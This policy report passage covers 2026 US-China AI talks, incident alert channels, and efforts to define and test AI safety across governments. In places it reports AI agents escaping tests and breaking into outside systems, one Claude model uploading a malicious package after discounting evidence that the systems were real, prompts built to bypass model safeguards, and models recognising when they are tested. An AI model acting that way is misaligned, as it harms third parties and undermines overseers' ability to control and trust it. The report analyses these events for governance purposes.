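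Xiao, who works at a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought the two governments were nevertheless coming to agree that AI safety and security are important. Xiao's evidence included Trump's orders of June 2026 and Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference in July. Xiao also criticised Beijing for not publishing an agenda for the talks, which left the United States to shape most of it.

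Distrust between the two governments grew over the same summer, even as they prepared to discuss shared AI risks. American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models and suggested sanctioning them. China's national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

### "SI" in one text, "AI" in the other

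In the days before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, though officials had met in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents related to national security.

Trump sounded less interested in public. On 24 September, the morning of the summit, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg observed that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy did not fully match.

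By the end of the visit, both governments had announced an agreement. The White House published the American text as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese text, a list of eight results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
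|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Agreed name for the technology | "Super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

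The two texts describe the same talks and the same channel, and there is no sign that either government objected to the other's word.

Chinese officials also described a commitment that is not in the American passage on AI. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides "can" continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. By the end of the visit, the leaders had agreed to do this, according to Foreign Minister Wang Yi's account in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). "Abuse" could cover a terrorist designing a weapon with AI, a company collecting personal data, or an activist making a satirical video.

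American officials were more concerned about where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

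The United States and China began with an alert channel, a step that some AI companies had recommended taking later. The day before the summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that governments should start with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. An alert channel is easier to agree on than a ban because neither government has to stop doing anything or let inspectors in.

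### What would count as an incident?

American descriptions of the channel's scope changed between September and November. In New York, Bessent had proposed notification of incidents that threaten national security. In a speech on 10 November, he referred to alerts about "serious incidents", according to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described these as incidents involving each country's models. A serious incident need not threaten national security, so the November description could be much broader.

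An incident in the summer of 2026 is a borderline case under both descriptions. During a test, an AI agent from OpenAI escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had kept them from helping his team defend itself, so the team used an open Chinese model. This was clearly a serious incident involving an American model, but it is much less clear that it threatened American national security. China had no obvious right to hear about it, even though a Chinese model helped to end it.

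The table applies the two descriptions to four imaginary events. The answers are guesses based on each government's own documents.

| Event | Threat to national security, as Washington might judge it | Threat to national security, as Beijing might judge it | Serious incident involving a country's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American test agent breaks into a Chinese bank | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
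| Criminals use a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Fake videos from an American model spread a political rumour in China | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A chatbot's bad medical advice injures 50 patients | No | Probably not | Unclear |

The third event would cause the most trouble. China's minister of state security ranked AI-made political rumours first among six AI risks, so Beijing might expect a warning or an explanation from Washington. Washington would probably treat the rumours as a matter of free expression and send nothing.

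The missing definition matters more if the governments have promised to notify each other through the channel than if they have only promised to keep it open. With a duty to notify, they would need the definition to determine when silence is a breach. Otherwise, either side can call whenever it is worried, and a precise definition might even discourage a useful call. Neither government's summary includes a duty to notify. Berkowitz noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which also began without such a duty. The 1963 agreement that created the line between Washington and Moscow provided only that it was for emergencies. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a separate agreement that required them to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

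The duty came eight years after the line, so an undefined channel can be a reasonable first step, but with AI there may not be eight years to take the second. Xiao warns that a government might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack, particularly if it has little time and distrusts the other side. He proposes starting with named contacts in the relevant agencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to.

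The two governments have lacked a reliable habit of talking during crises. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, and the Chinese side declined. Both sides knew what had happened, so a shared definition or a list of AI incidents would not have led China to take the call. The September 2026 summit addressed this problem separately, with an agreement to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible.

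### Shenzhen: guardrails and military decisions

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent had said that the AI dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. If they had shared these in detail, each side would have learned something about what the other means by a safe model.

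After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) treated this as an agreement. When the interviewer asked what the minimum was, Trump replied that he and Xi had not gone into definitions. B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish summary of a Reuters report, gives the same answer.

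"Minimum guardrails" could mean a ban on AI-designed pathogens, a rule that models must pass a test before release, or the alert channel the two governments already had. Until the term is defined, neither side can break the agreement, so it is better described as a shared opinion that some limits would be good.

Bessent reported something more definite the next day. He told the television channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he called one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the commitment:

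- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The first version covers far more than the other two. The radar-hunting drone from the UN talks on autonomous weapons chooses its own target, so the first version would require a person to take part in that choice. One strike on one radar is probably not a major military operation, so the other versions would allow the drone to act alone. The word "involved" is also vague. It covers an officer who approves each strike, and perhaps also one who launched the drone six hours earlier and is no longer monitoring it.

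The understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. Bessent described it in a television interview. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes Xi's call to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

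That same week, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were meeting in Geneva, where the United States and Russia resisted a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States was willing to tell China that humans should be involved in military decisions, but not to start writing a treaty on the subject with 127 other parties.

Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements and needed careful management. This position is consistent with his remark about guardrails if he meant arrangements between two governments without international supervision. It leaves little room for the framework that Guterres proposed four days later.

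### Did the definitions hold the talks back?

The US-China talks did not collapse, so this report has to apply the three-part test to what they left out. By late November 2026 the two governments had not announced common limits on models, a shared test or any duty to report.

The first condition is that a government objected to the meaning of a term during the talks. There is no public record of any government doing so, even over the name of the technology. Trump said that he and Xi did not discuss definitions in Shenzhen, so a dispute over definitions is very unlikely to have stopped them there.

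The incident channel partly meets the second condition, because a definition of "incident" would determine when each government should send an alert, though the effect would be small while alerts are optional. A definition of "minimum" would matter more, because it would turn a shared opinion into a promise that a government could break.

The third condition is that a settled definition would have been enough for a deal, but chips and rivalry better explain the lack of one. ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that on 13 September Trump played down the need for such checks because he worried about losing America's edge to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Better definitions of "incident"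 and "guardrail" would not have changed either policy.

Xiao also thinks the main obstacles are political. Experts from both countries already discuss many technical questions in unofficial meetings. Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. In November, Washington imposed new chip restrictions just before the leaders met, but they still talked about AI and, by Bessent's account, agreed on human involvement in military decisions. So chip restrictions do not prevent every agreement either, at least when the agreement requires few concessions.

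Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had expected roughly that outcome before the Washington summit. Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but that the leaders only needed to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)).

One could object that rivalry is part of how the two governments define safety, since each definition includes a demand on the other. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If being ahead of China is a safety measure, every Chinese advance makes Americans less safe by definition. China's minister of state security counts foreign export controls as an AI risk.

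The objection is fair, but it does not show that unclear words are the problem. Officials in Washington and Beijing understand what the other side means by a technological lead, and they disagree about who should have it. A joint glossary would record that disagreement without resolving it. It might still help on subjects where neither side gains from the other's failure, such as a runaway AI agent in a bank's network or a criminal group with a biology model.

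Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they publish a definition of an incident and a duty to report one, the September texts probably left these out because the two governments needed more time. If they agree on a definition but still refuse a duty to report, the lack of a definition was not what prevented them from accepting one.

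## Standards, mapped frameworks and joint tests, 2019 to 2026

Governments have cooperated more easily on technical details than on limits for AI. Since 2019 they have adopted a common definition of an AI system, matched their risk frameworks line by line and tested the same models together, without agreeing on what AI safety means. Most of this work lets officials in different countries describe a system or a precaution in the same way, and each government then draws its own conclusions. Agreeing on a common description is harder for AI incidents, because the definition determines whether anyone has to report an event.

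### One definition of an AI system

In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI. The recommendation defined an AI system as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023, which the OECD explained in a memorandum (OECD, 2024).

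In the OECD's revised text, a system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", since a system can learn objectives that nobody wrote down. The system must infer from its input how to generate its outputs, which now include "content". This wording covers a chatbot that writes a poem more clearly than the old wording did. The revision also notes that some systems keep adapting after deployment.

The EU's AI Act uses the OECD's revised definition with small changes, as Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* had predicted. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which the EU, Britain and the United States signed in September 2024, also uses it with small changes. California's SB 53 defines an AI model in similar words. American federal law still has the OECD's 2019 definition almost word for word, so "Super Intelligence"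 legally means roughly what the OECD meant by AI that year.

Governments could easily accept a broad definition of AI because it creates no duties by itself. Under the AI Act, a spam filter and a frontier model can both be AI systems, but the serious duties depend on separate definitions of high-risk use and systemic risk. Even so, the EU needed several attempts to define AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal relied on a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods, and lawmakers replaced that definition.

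In a post that The Living Library reprinted, the OECD argued that a common definition "allows for interoperability across jurisdictions". A common definition helps, but only by giving countries a shared vocabulary. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one country may classify a system as low risk and another may classify it as high risk. Both can use the OECD's definition and still require completely different tests. Governments can also interpret the same words differently. In February 2025 the Commission issued guidance that excludes some basic data processing and simple prediction software from the AI Act's definition, and no other government has to follow it.

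### The 65 terms the EU and the United States agreed on

The EU and the United States went further and wrote a joint glossary through their Trade and Technology Council, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. They published the first edition, with 65 terms, on 31 May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. It gives the European and American candidates for each term side by side, followed by the agreed version.

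One of the 65 terms is "safety". The European candidate definition concerned accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by mistakes in designing or training a system. The American candidate came from an international standard, and the experts adopted it unchanged. By this definition, a safe AI system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions".

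The EU and the United States agreed on a definition of safety, which complicates the idea that governments can define AI but not its safety. However, the definition omits most of what they disagree about. Recruitment software that rejects every applicant over 50 endangers nobody's life or property, so it could be safe under the glossary's definition and still break EU law. The definition also does not specify who sets the "defined conditions" or how much danger is too much.

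The experts set aside another 41 terms as "pending", mostly to avoid interfering with laws still under discussion. These included "artificial intelligence" itself, along with "harm", "risk", "incident" and "misuse". Safety was easier to define than harm, probably because no law under discussion depended on its definition. *Dispatch from Bletchley Park* (Andrijanič and Lawler, 2023) noted the result that November, when the transatlantic partners widely agreed on a "risk-based" approach to AI but differed over what the term meant.

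The US and EU announced a second edition of their shared AI taxonomy in April 2024 at a meeting in Leuven, Belgium, according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024). The new edition added 13 terms and amended 24. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act by then, so the experts could take their definition of "deep fake" from it. They used the OECD's definition of "AI system". They did not add "harm", "risk", "incident" or "misuse", and they left "safety" unchanged.

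In the second edition, the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's experts reported that outsiders had not commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, and took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. The evidence is weak, because only 34 contributions arrived and people rarely write to a government about a definition that doesn't affect them.

### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk is meant to help companies work out whether a precaution they take for one government will satisfy another, which a shared glossary doesn't do. The United States and Singapore published one in October 2023, the first that either had completed jointly with another government, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI).

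The crosswalk maps NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary American guide to finding and reducing risks, to AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A company using AI Verify answers yes, no or not applicable to a list of checks under 11 principles and keeps documents as evidence.

NIST (2023) matched only broad categories. In May 2025 the two agencies published a finer crosswalk for generative AI, in which NIST (2025) matched individual actions to individual checks. A company can use it like this:

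1. It picks an American action, such as GV-1.3-007. The code means the seventh suggested action under section 1.3 of the "Govern" part of the framework. NIST suggests that the company devise a plan to stop developing or deploying a generative AI system whose risk is unacceptable.
2. It finds that code in the crosswalk's left-hand column. The right-hand column gives "Safety 4.3.1".
3. It looks up check 4.3.1 in AI Verify, which calls for a documented risk assessment for each use of the system. The assessment must include a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable.
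4. It files the same plan as evidence for both frameworks.

This match is about as close as any can be, but it is only partial in the other direction, because Singapore's check 4.3.1 also covers the system's intended uses, its limitations and any later adaptation of the model. The crosswalk matches the check to a dozen American actions, so a company that has written only the halt plan has not completed it.

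A matched row can also hide a difference in timing. NIST suggests that, before developing a highly capable model, a company write a plan for testing whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The crosswalk matches this to check 4.4.1, under which the company assesses such misuse before deployment. A company could therefore meet check 4.4.1 even if it trained a model and used it internally for six months without assessing it for such misuse.

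The 2025 crosswalk, for example, has no match for any of the ten checks that AI Verify lists under "Reproducibility". One of these checks has companies that buy a model from an outside supplier assess the supplier's claims about accuracy. A company could complete every American action for generative AI and still have to do these ten checks separately. The 2023 crosswalk matched several of them to NIST's general framework, so the gap is in the guidance on generative AI and is not a disagreement about whether results should be repeatable.

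Crosswalks also go out of date. The 2023 version refers to a check called "Safety 4.5.4", but Singapore revised AI Verify in May 2025 and the current edition has no check with that number.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes two other limits. The agencies did not map AI Verify's software tests, which measure things like fairness and robustness, because NIST's framework has no testing software to match them with. AI Verify also has no pass mark, so two companies can give the same answers to every matched check even if one company's product is much more dangerous than the other's.

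The crosswalk saves a company some paperwork, but neither government accepts a decision by the other, so MDDI overstated the result when it said the crosswalk had achieved interoperability between the two countries' frameworks. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* warns that listing a crosswalk does not mean either framework fully covers the other. It also lists crosswalks with Japanese and Korean guidance, but none with a Chinese framework.

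Still, a great advantage of the method is that it works even if the two sides classify a harm differently. Some American actions concern ways to trace whether a picture or text came from AI, such as invisible watermarks. NIST labels the relevant risk "information integrity", while Singapore puts the matching checks under "Safety", but engineers can install the watermark without knowing which label is right.

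### International and European standards

A crosswalk between each pair of countries would soon become unmanageable. Ten national frameworks would need 45 crosswalks, but only ten if each framework were matched to one international standard.

The main candidates come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which includes American, Chinese and European experts. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) standardises the field's basic vocabulary. Europe's standards bodies adopted it unchanged in 2023, so the national standards organisations of 34 countries, including Britain and Turkey, must implement it.

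ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company has to write a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the effects of its systems and keep reviewing all of this, and an independent auditor can certify that it does. China adopted the text as a national standard in 2024. In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) pairs the standard's section on staff roles and reporting concerns with AI Verify's accountability checks. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* quotes Wael William Diab, who chairs the ISO/IEC committee, praising the mapping as a practical step towards global harmonisation.

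Some matches to the standard are loose. A crosswalk that Microsoft prepared and NIST hosts matches the American guidance on safely retiring old AI systems to a section on operating and monitoring them, but a company could monitor a system well and have no plan for switching it off.

Governments as different as those of China and Singapore can accept ISO/IEC 42001 because it sets requirements for a company's procedures and lets the company set many of its own goals. A Chinese firm using it to manage the risk of forbidden political content can obtain the same certificate as a European firm using it to manage the risk of discrimination. A foreign regulator therefore learns little from the certificate about whether a particular model is dangerous.

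In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, covering subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 was a poor fit because it mainly covers how an organisation is managed, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights from a specific product. In October 2025 the European bodies instead released a separate draft on quality management for comment, written for the Act. Their work ran late, which was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules.

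Wasi and colleagues want a technical layer to work alongside such laws. Each AI system would carry a machine-readable label giving its results on bias, its energy use and the origin of its training data. Laws would set the requirements, and the label would show how a system performs against them. The researchers liken the label to the list of software components that US government buyers began requiring from suppliers, which spread through purchasing rules without a treaty.

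The proposal fits the problem well, since regulators can use the same number while setting different limits. But choosing what to put on the label means deciding which harms matter, and the three main items leave out help with weapons and evasion of human control. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that AI models are harder to certify than office procedures, because a model may behave differently on untested inputs. They also acknowledge that large companies can shape standards to keep out small competitors.

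There may also be too many standards already. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which to follow. One lesson it draws from other industries, including nanotechnology and telecommunications, is to settle definitions and measurements early, though it is already a bit late to do this for AI.

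### What companies report under the Hiroshima framework

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, through talks it called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how companies follow the code. Its topics include how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD says the questionnaire is meant to make companies' precautions more transparent and easier to compare.

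Thirteen companies promised to take part at the start. Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu and NTT, and six were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025, the OECD analysed the first 20 responses. That is a respectable number for a voluntary scheme, particularly since it includes several leading developers, but a tiny share of the companies that build or adapt AI models.

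All the companies answer the same questions, but they describe themselves in their own words, and nobody checks the answers. One developer might report that it tests for "unacceptable risks" and mean weapons, while another gives the same answer and means offensive language. A regulator can use the reports to decide what to ask next, but to rely on them it would need the underlying test results and enough detail to repeat the tests.

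### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

The government institutes in the international network, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, have tried to produce that kind of evidence. They have published three rounds of joint tests.

| Published | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, and ability in several languages |
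| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Several open and closed models | AI agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first round of joint tests to see whether different laboratories could test one model together. In the third round, the institutes studied how to test agents and chose not to rank the models.

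The second round, led by Singapore's institute, is the most relevant to what counts as safe. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Cantonese, Farsi, French, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, and some tried to bypass a model's safeguards. A language model then classified each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language also reviewed answers.

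The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The software judge and the human reviewers also disagreed about some answers, more often in some languages than in others. These disagreements matter because a government cannot check thousands of answers by hand and will want to rely on the software.

The software and a human reviewer can give similar overall scores and still disagree about individual answers. Suppose each accepts 90 answers out of 100. They may have rejected the same ten, or each may have rejected a different ten, in which case they disagreed about 20. An institute that wants to use another's result therefore needs to know how often the judges agreed as well as the score.

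Afterwards the testers recommended clearer instructions for human reviewers and translations that suit the local culture. Clearer instructions would settle some disputes, such as how to mark an answer that opens with a refusal and then supplies half the information. Other disputes come from differences in national law. Explaining how to buy cannabis, for example, is ordinary consumer advice in Canada but assistance with a crime in Singapore, and both countries belong to the network. A joint test can handle this by recording the model's answer and letting each government mark it separately.

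The institutes also have to decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in normal use, a distinction made in the AI Security Institute's summary of the network's 2025 discussions in San Diego. A government worried about weapons will want to measure the best possible performance, since a determined criminal will keep trying, while one worried about bad medical advice will want to measure normal use. The network did not agree on how flexible a standard template for reporting results should be.

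In July 2026, network members published separate papers on some of the remaining questions. According to the AI Security Institute, the French institute suggested that evaluators with limited money first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Singapore's institute examined how to test a complete product, since a safe model can become dangerous once somebody connects it to email and a bank account. The French advice is sensible, but the network cannot fully follow it as a group because its members have no common decision to make.

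### Would the Claude break-ins count as incidents?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

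Most people would call these AI incidents. Whether anybody had to report them depends on the definition.

| Definition | What counts | The Claude cases |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Injury, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | Incidents if they caused such harm, otherwise "hazards"; no duty to report |
| EU AI Act and code | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Probably reportable if the breach was serious |
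| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain dangerous deception of the developer | Not reportable |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Harm to networks or data above set levels | Not reportable by Anthropic; perhaps by a victim in China |

The OECD's 2024 definitions distinguish incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly have caused it. A break-in that damaged a company's systems is an incident. The malicious package was at least a hazard from the moment it appeared, and would become an incident if it damaged the computer of someone who installed it. Because the definitions include hazards, they also cover near misses. They are for classifying and counting events, and do not require anyone to report them.

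The EU AI Act's definition requires serious harm, which a brief intrusion may not cause. If the model read customers' personal data, the case might qualify as a breach of rights. The code of practice for general-purpose models is clearer. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and its examples include cyberattacks. Someone still has to decide what "serious" means, and whether the EU's rules apply to a test that took place elsewhere and harmed a company outside Europe.

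California's SB 53 covers frontier models that run out of control, but it would probably not have required a report on any of the four cases. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk must reach the law's high threshold for casualties or property damage. Deception counts only if a model uses it against its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and Anthropic found no concealment. The public learned about these cases because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

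China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, apply to organisations that run networks there. If Claude broke into a Chinese company's network, the company might have to report the damage if it was large enough, for example a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Anthropic would not have to report it, because it does not offer its service in China. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require chatbot providers to tell the authorities when they discover illegal content. A Chinese provider may therefore have to report a forbidden political answer under those measures, but not an agent that escapes from a laboratory test.

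The four definitions give different results partly because they serve different purposes. The OECD wants statistics, California wants warning of disasters, and China's cybersecurity rules are for the victims of attacks. These differences are reasonable within each country, but they make it harder for governments to compare reports. An EU regulator with a report on a Claude break-in could find that California had never received one, even though neither Anthropic nor California had done anything wrong.

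A common form would solve only part of this. Two governments could use it to compare the reports they have, but events that only one of them counts would still be missing from the other's reports. NIST suggests that organisations agree on the minimum details to report about an incident, such as the date, the system, a description, the effects and the people affected. An engineer in any of these places could fill in such a form for the Claude cases. The OECD proposed a longer common format in 2025.

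### Which level each effort has reached

The table places each effort on the three levels of interoperability: shared vocabulary, shared evidence and legal recognition.

| Effort | Vocabulary | Evidence | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an AI system | Yes | No | No |
| EU-US glossary | Yes, without "harm", "risk" or "incident" | No | No |
| US-Singapore crosswalk | Yes | Partly; one document can serve both frameworks | No |
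| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | Yes, about a company's procedures | No general duty to accept certificates |
| European standards for the AI Act | Yes | Yes, once they are ready | Within the EU |
| Hiroshima framework | Common questions | Unchecked statements by companies | No |
| Joint tests | Common tasks | Yes, though no regulator has to use it | No |
| Incident definitions | Partly | Partly, through common forms | No |

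Only the European standards lead to recognition, because the EU's members already share a law, a market and a court. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the EU can let testing bodies in a non-EU country carry out the Act's inspections if it has an agreement with that country. Those bodies would apply European requirements, so their government would not have to adopt the EU's definition of safety at home.

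Singapore already has mutual recognition agreements for a much simpler technology. It gives smart home devices such as cameras and routers a cybersecurity label with up to four levels, and it agreed with Finland in 2021 and Germany in 2022 to recognise some of each other's labels. Those governments only had to agree on a type of product and a short list of checks, such as whether devices all share the same default password, and nobody has yet written such a list for frontier models.

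## What a shared definition would have to contain

To share a definition of AI safety for frontier models, governments would have to agree on which harms they want to prevent, which systems the definition covers, which thresholds require someone to act, what counts as an incident, what evidence they will accept, and how to update these terms. They already have usable wording for much of this. They are furthest apart on thresholds and evidence, where the wording could decide whether a company may release a model.

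### The six parts

A list of harms could start with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, because the EU's code, California's law and China's framework all cover them. AI-generchild sexual abuse material would be a good fourth. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, cites an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries into sexualised deepfakes. Beyond these, the lists differ. The US order of June 2026 is mainly about cyberattacks and theft of technology, China would want to add political rumours and limits on chip exports, and many developing countries would want to add lack of access to AI.

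The OECD's definition of an AI system is too broad to settle which systems an agreement covers, since it includes spam filters. The EU, California and Korea therefore add a threshold for the compute used to train a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that evaluators should instead examine the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, surroundings and users. Suppose two hospitals buy the same model. One uses it to draft letters, and the other lets it run commands on the servers that hold patients' records. The training compute is identical, but the second hospital takes a much bigger risk. An agreement would need a further criterion for agents like the second hospital's, perhaps whether the system can act on outside computers without a person approving each step.

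Military systems are a larger gap. The EU's AI Act exempts them, and the General Assembly barred its scientific panel from studying them. Any baseline that the United States, China and the EU could all sign would almost certainly leave them out too.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals and finds suggested compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the strictest proposal would have regulated it, but it falls far below the loosest threshold. The EU's threshold is also 10²⁵, while California and Korea set theirs at 10²⁶.

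Researchers like compute thresholds because officials can measure compute and only a few companies make the chips. But compute does not measure danger. The American nuclear regulator set a goal of keeping the chance of reactor core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Nobody has the data to set a similar figure for AI. Companies have set their own danger levels, which no outsider verifies. Governments could use compute to choose which models to test, but they would still have to agree on which test results should stop a release. Ministers meeting in Seoul planned to work on this but never produced a proposal.

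Existing legal definitions of an incident differ most on how serious an event must be to count. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue that a common definition could let national monitoring systems work together. They add that any reporting protocol has to specify who reports to whom, what they must report, and how large an incident must be to require a report.

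How large a harm must be to count greatly affects the number of reports. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), recorded AI incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60% concerned unreliable or insecure systems, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. A definition limited to catastrophes would leave out nearly all of these incidents. The figures come from an OECD database that relies on news articles, so part of the rise may reflect more news coverage of AI.

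Agreeing on evidence is difficult because the tests are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a test is more informative when a model fails it. A model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

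Governments would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If officials must prove that a model is dangerous, a model whose safety is uncertain goes on sale. Requiring developers to prove safety may leave them unable to release any frontier model, because nobody can yet fully explain how these models reach their conclusions. A possible compromise is a safety case, a document in which the developer identifies the hazards, describes how each could lead to harm, and argues from evidence that its precautions keep the risk below the regulator's limit. Two regulators with different limits could use the same safety case and reach their own decisions.

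They would need to see the evidence, though, and often they can't. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The US government's tests under the June order are classified. The panel also says that some models recognise when someone is testing them, which makes even honestly reported results less reliable.

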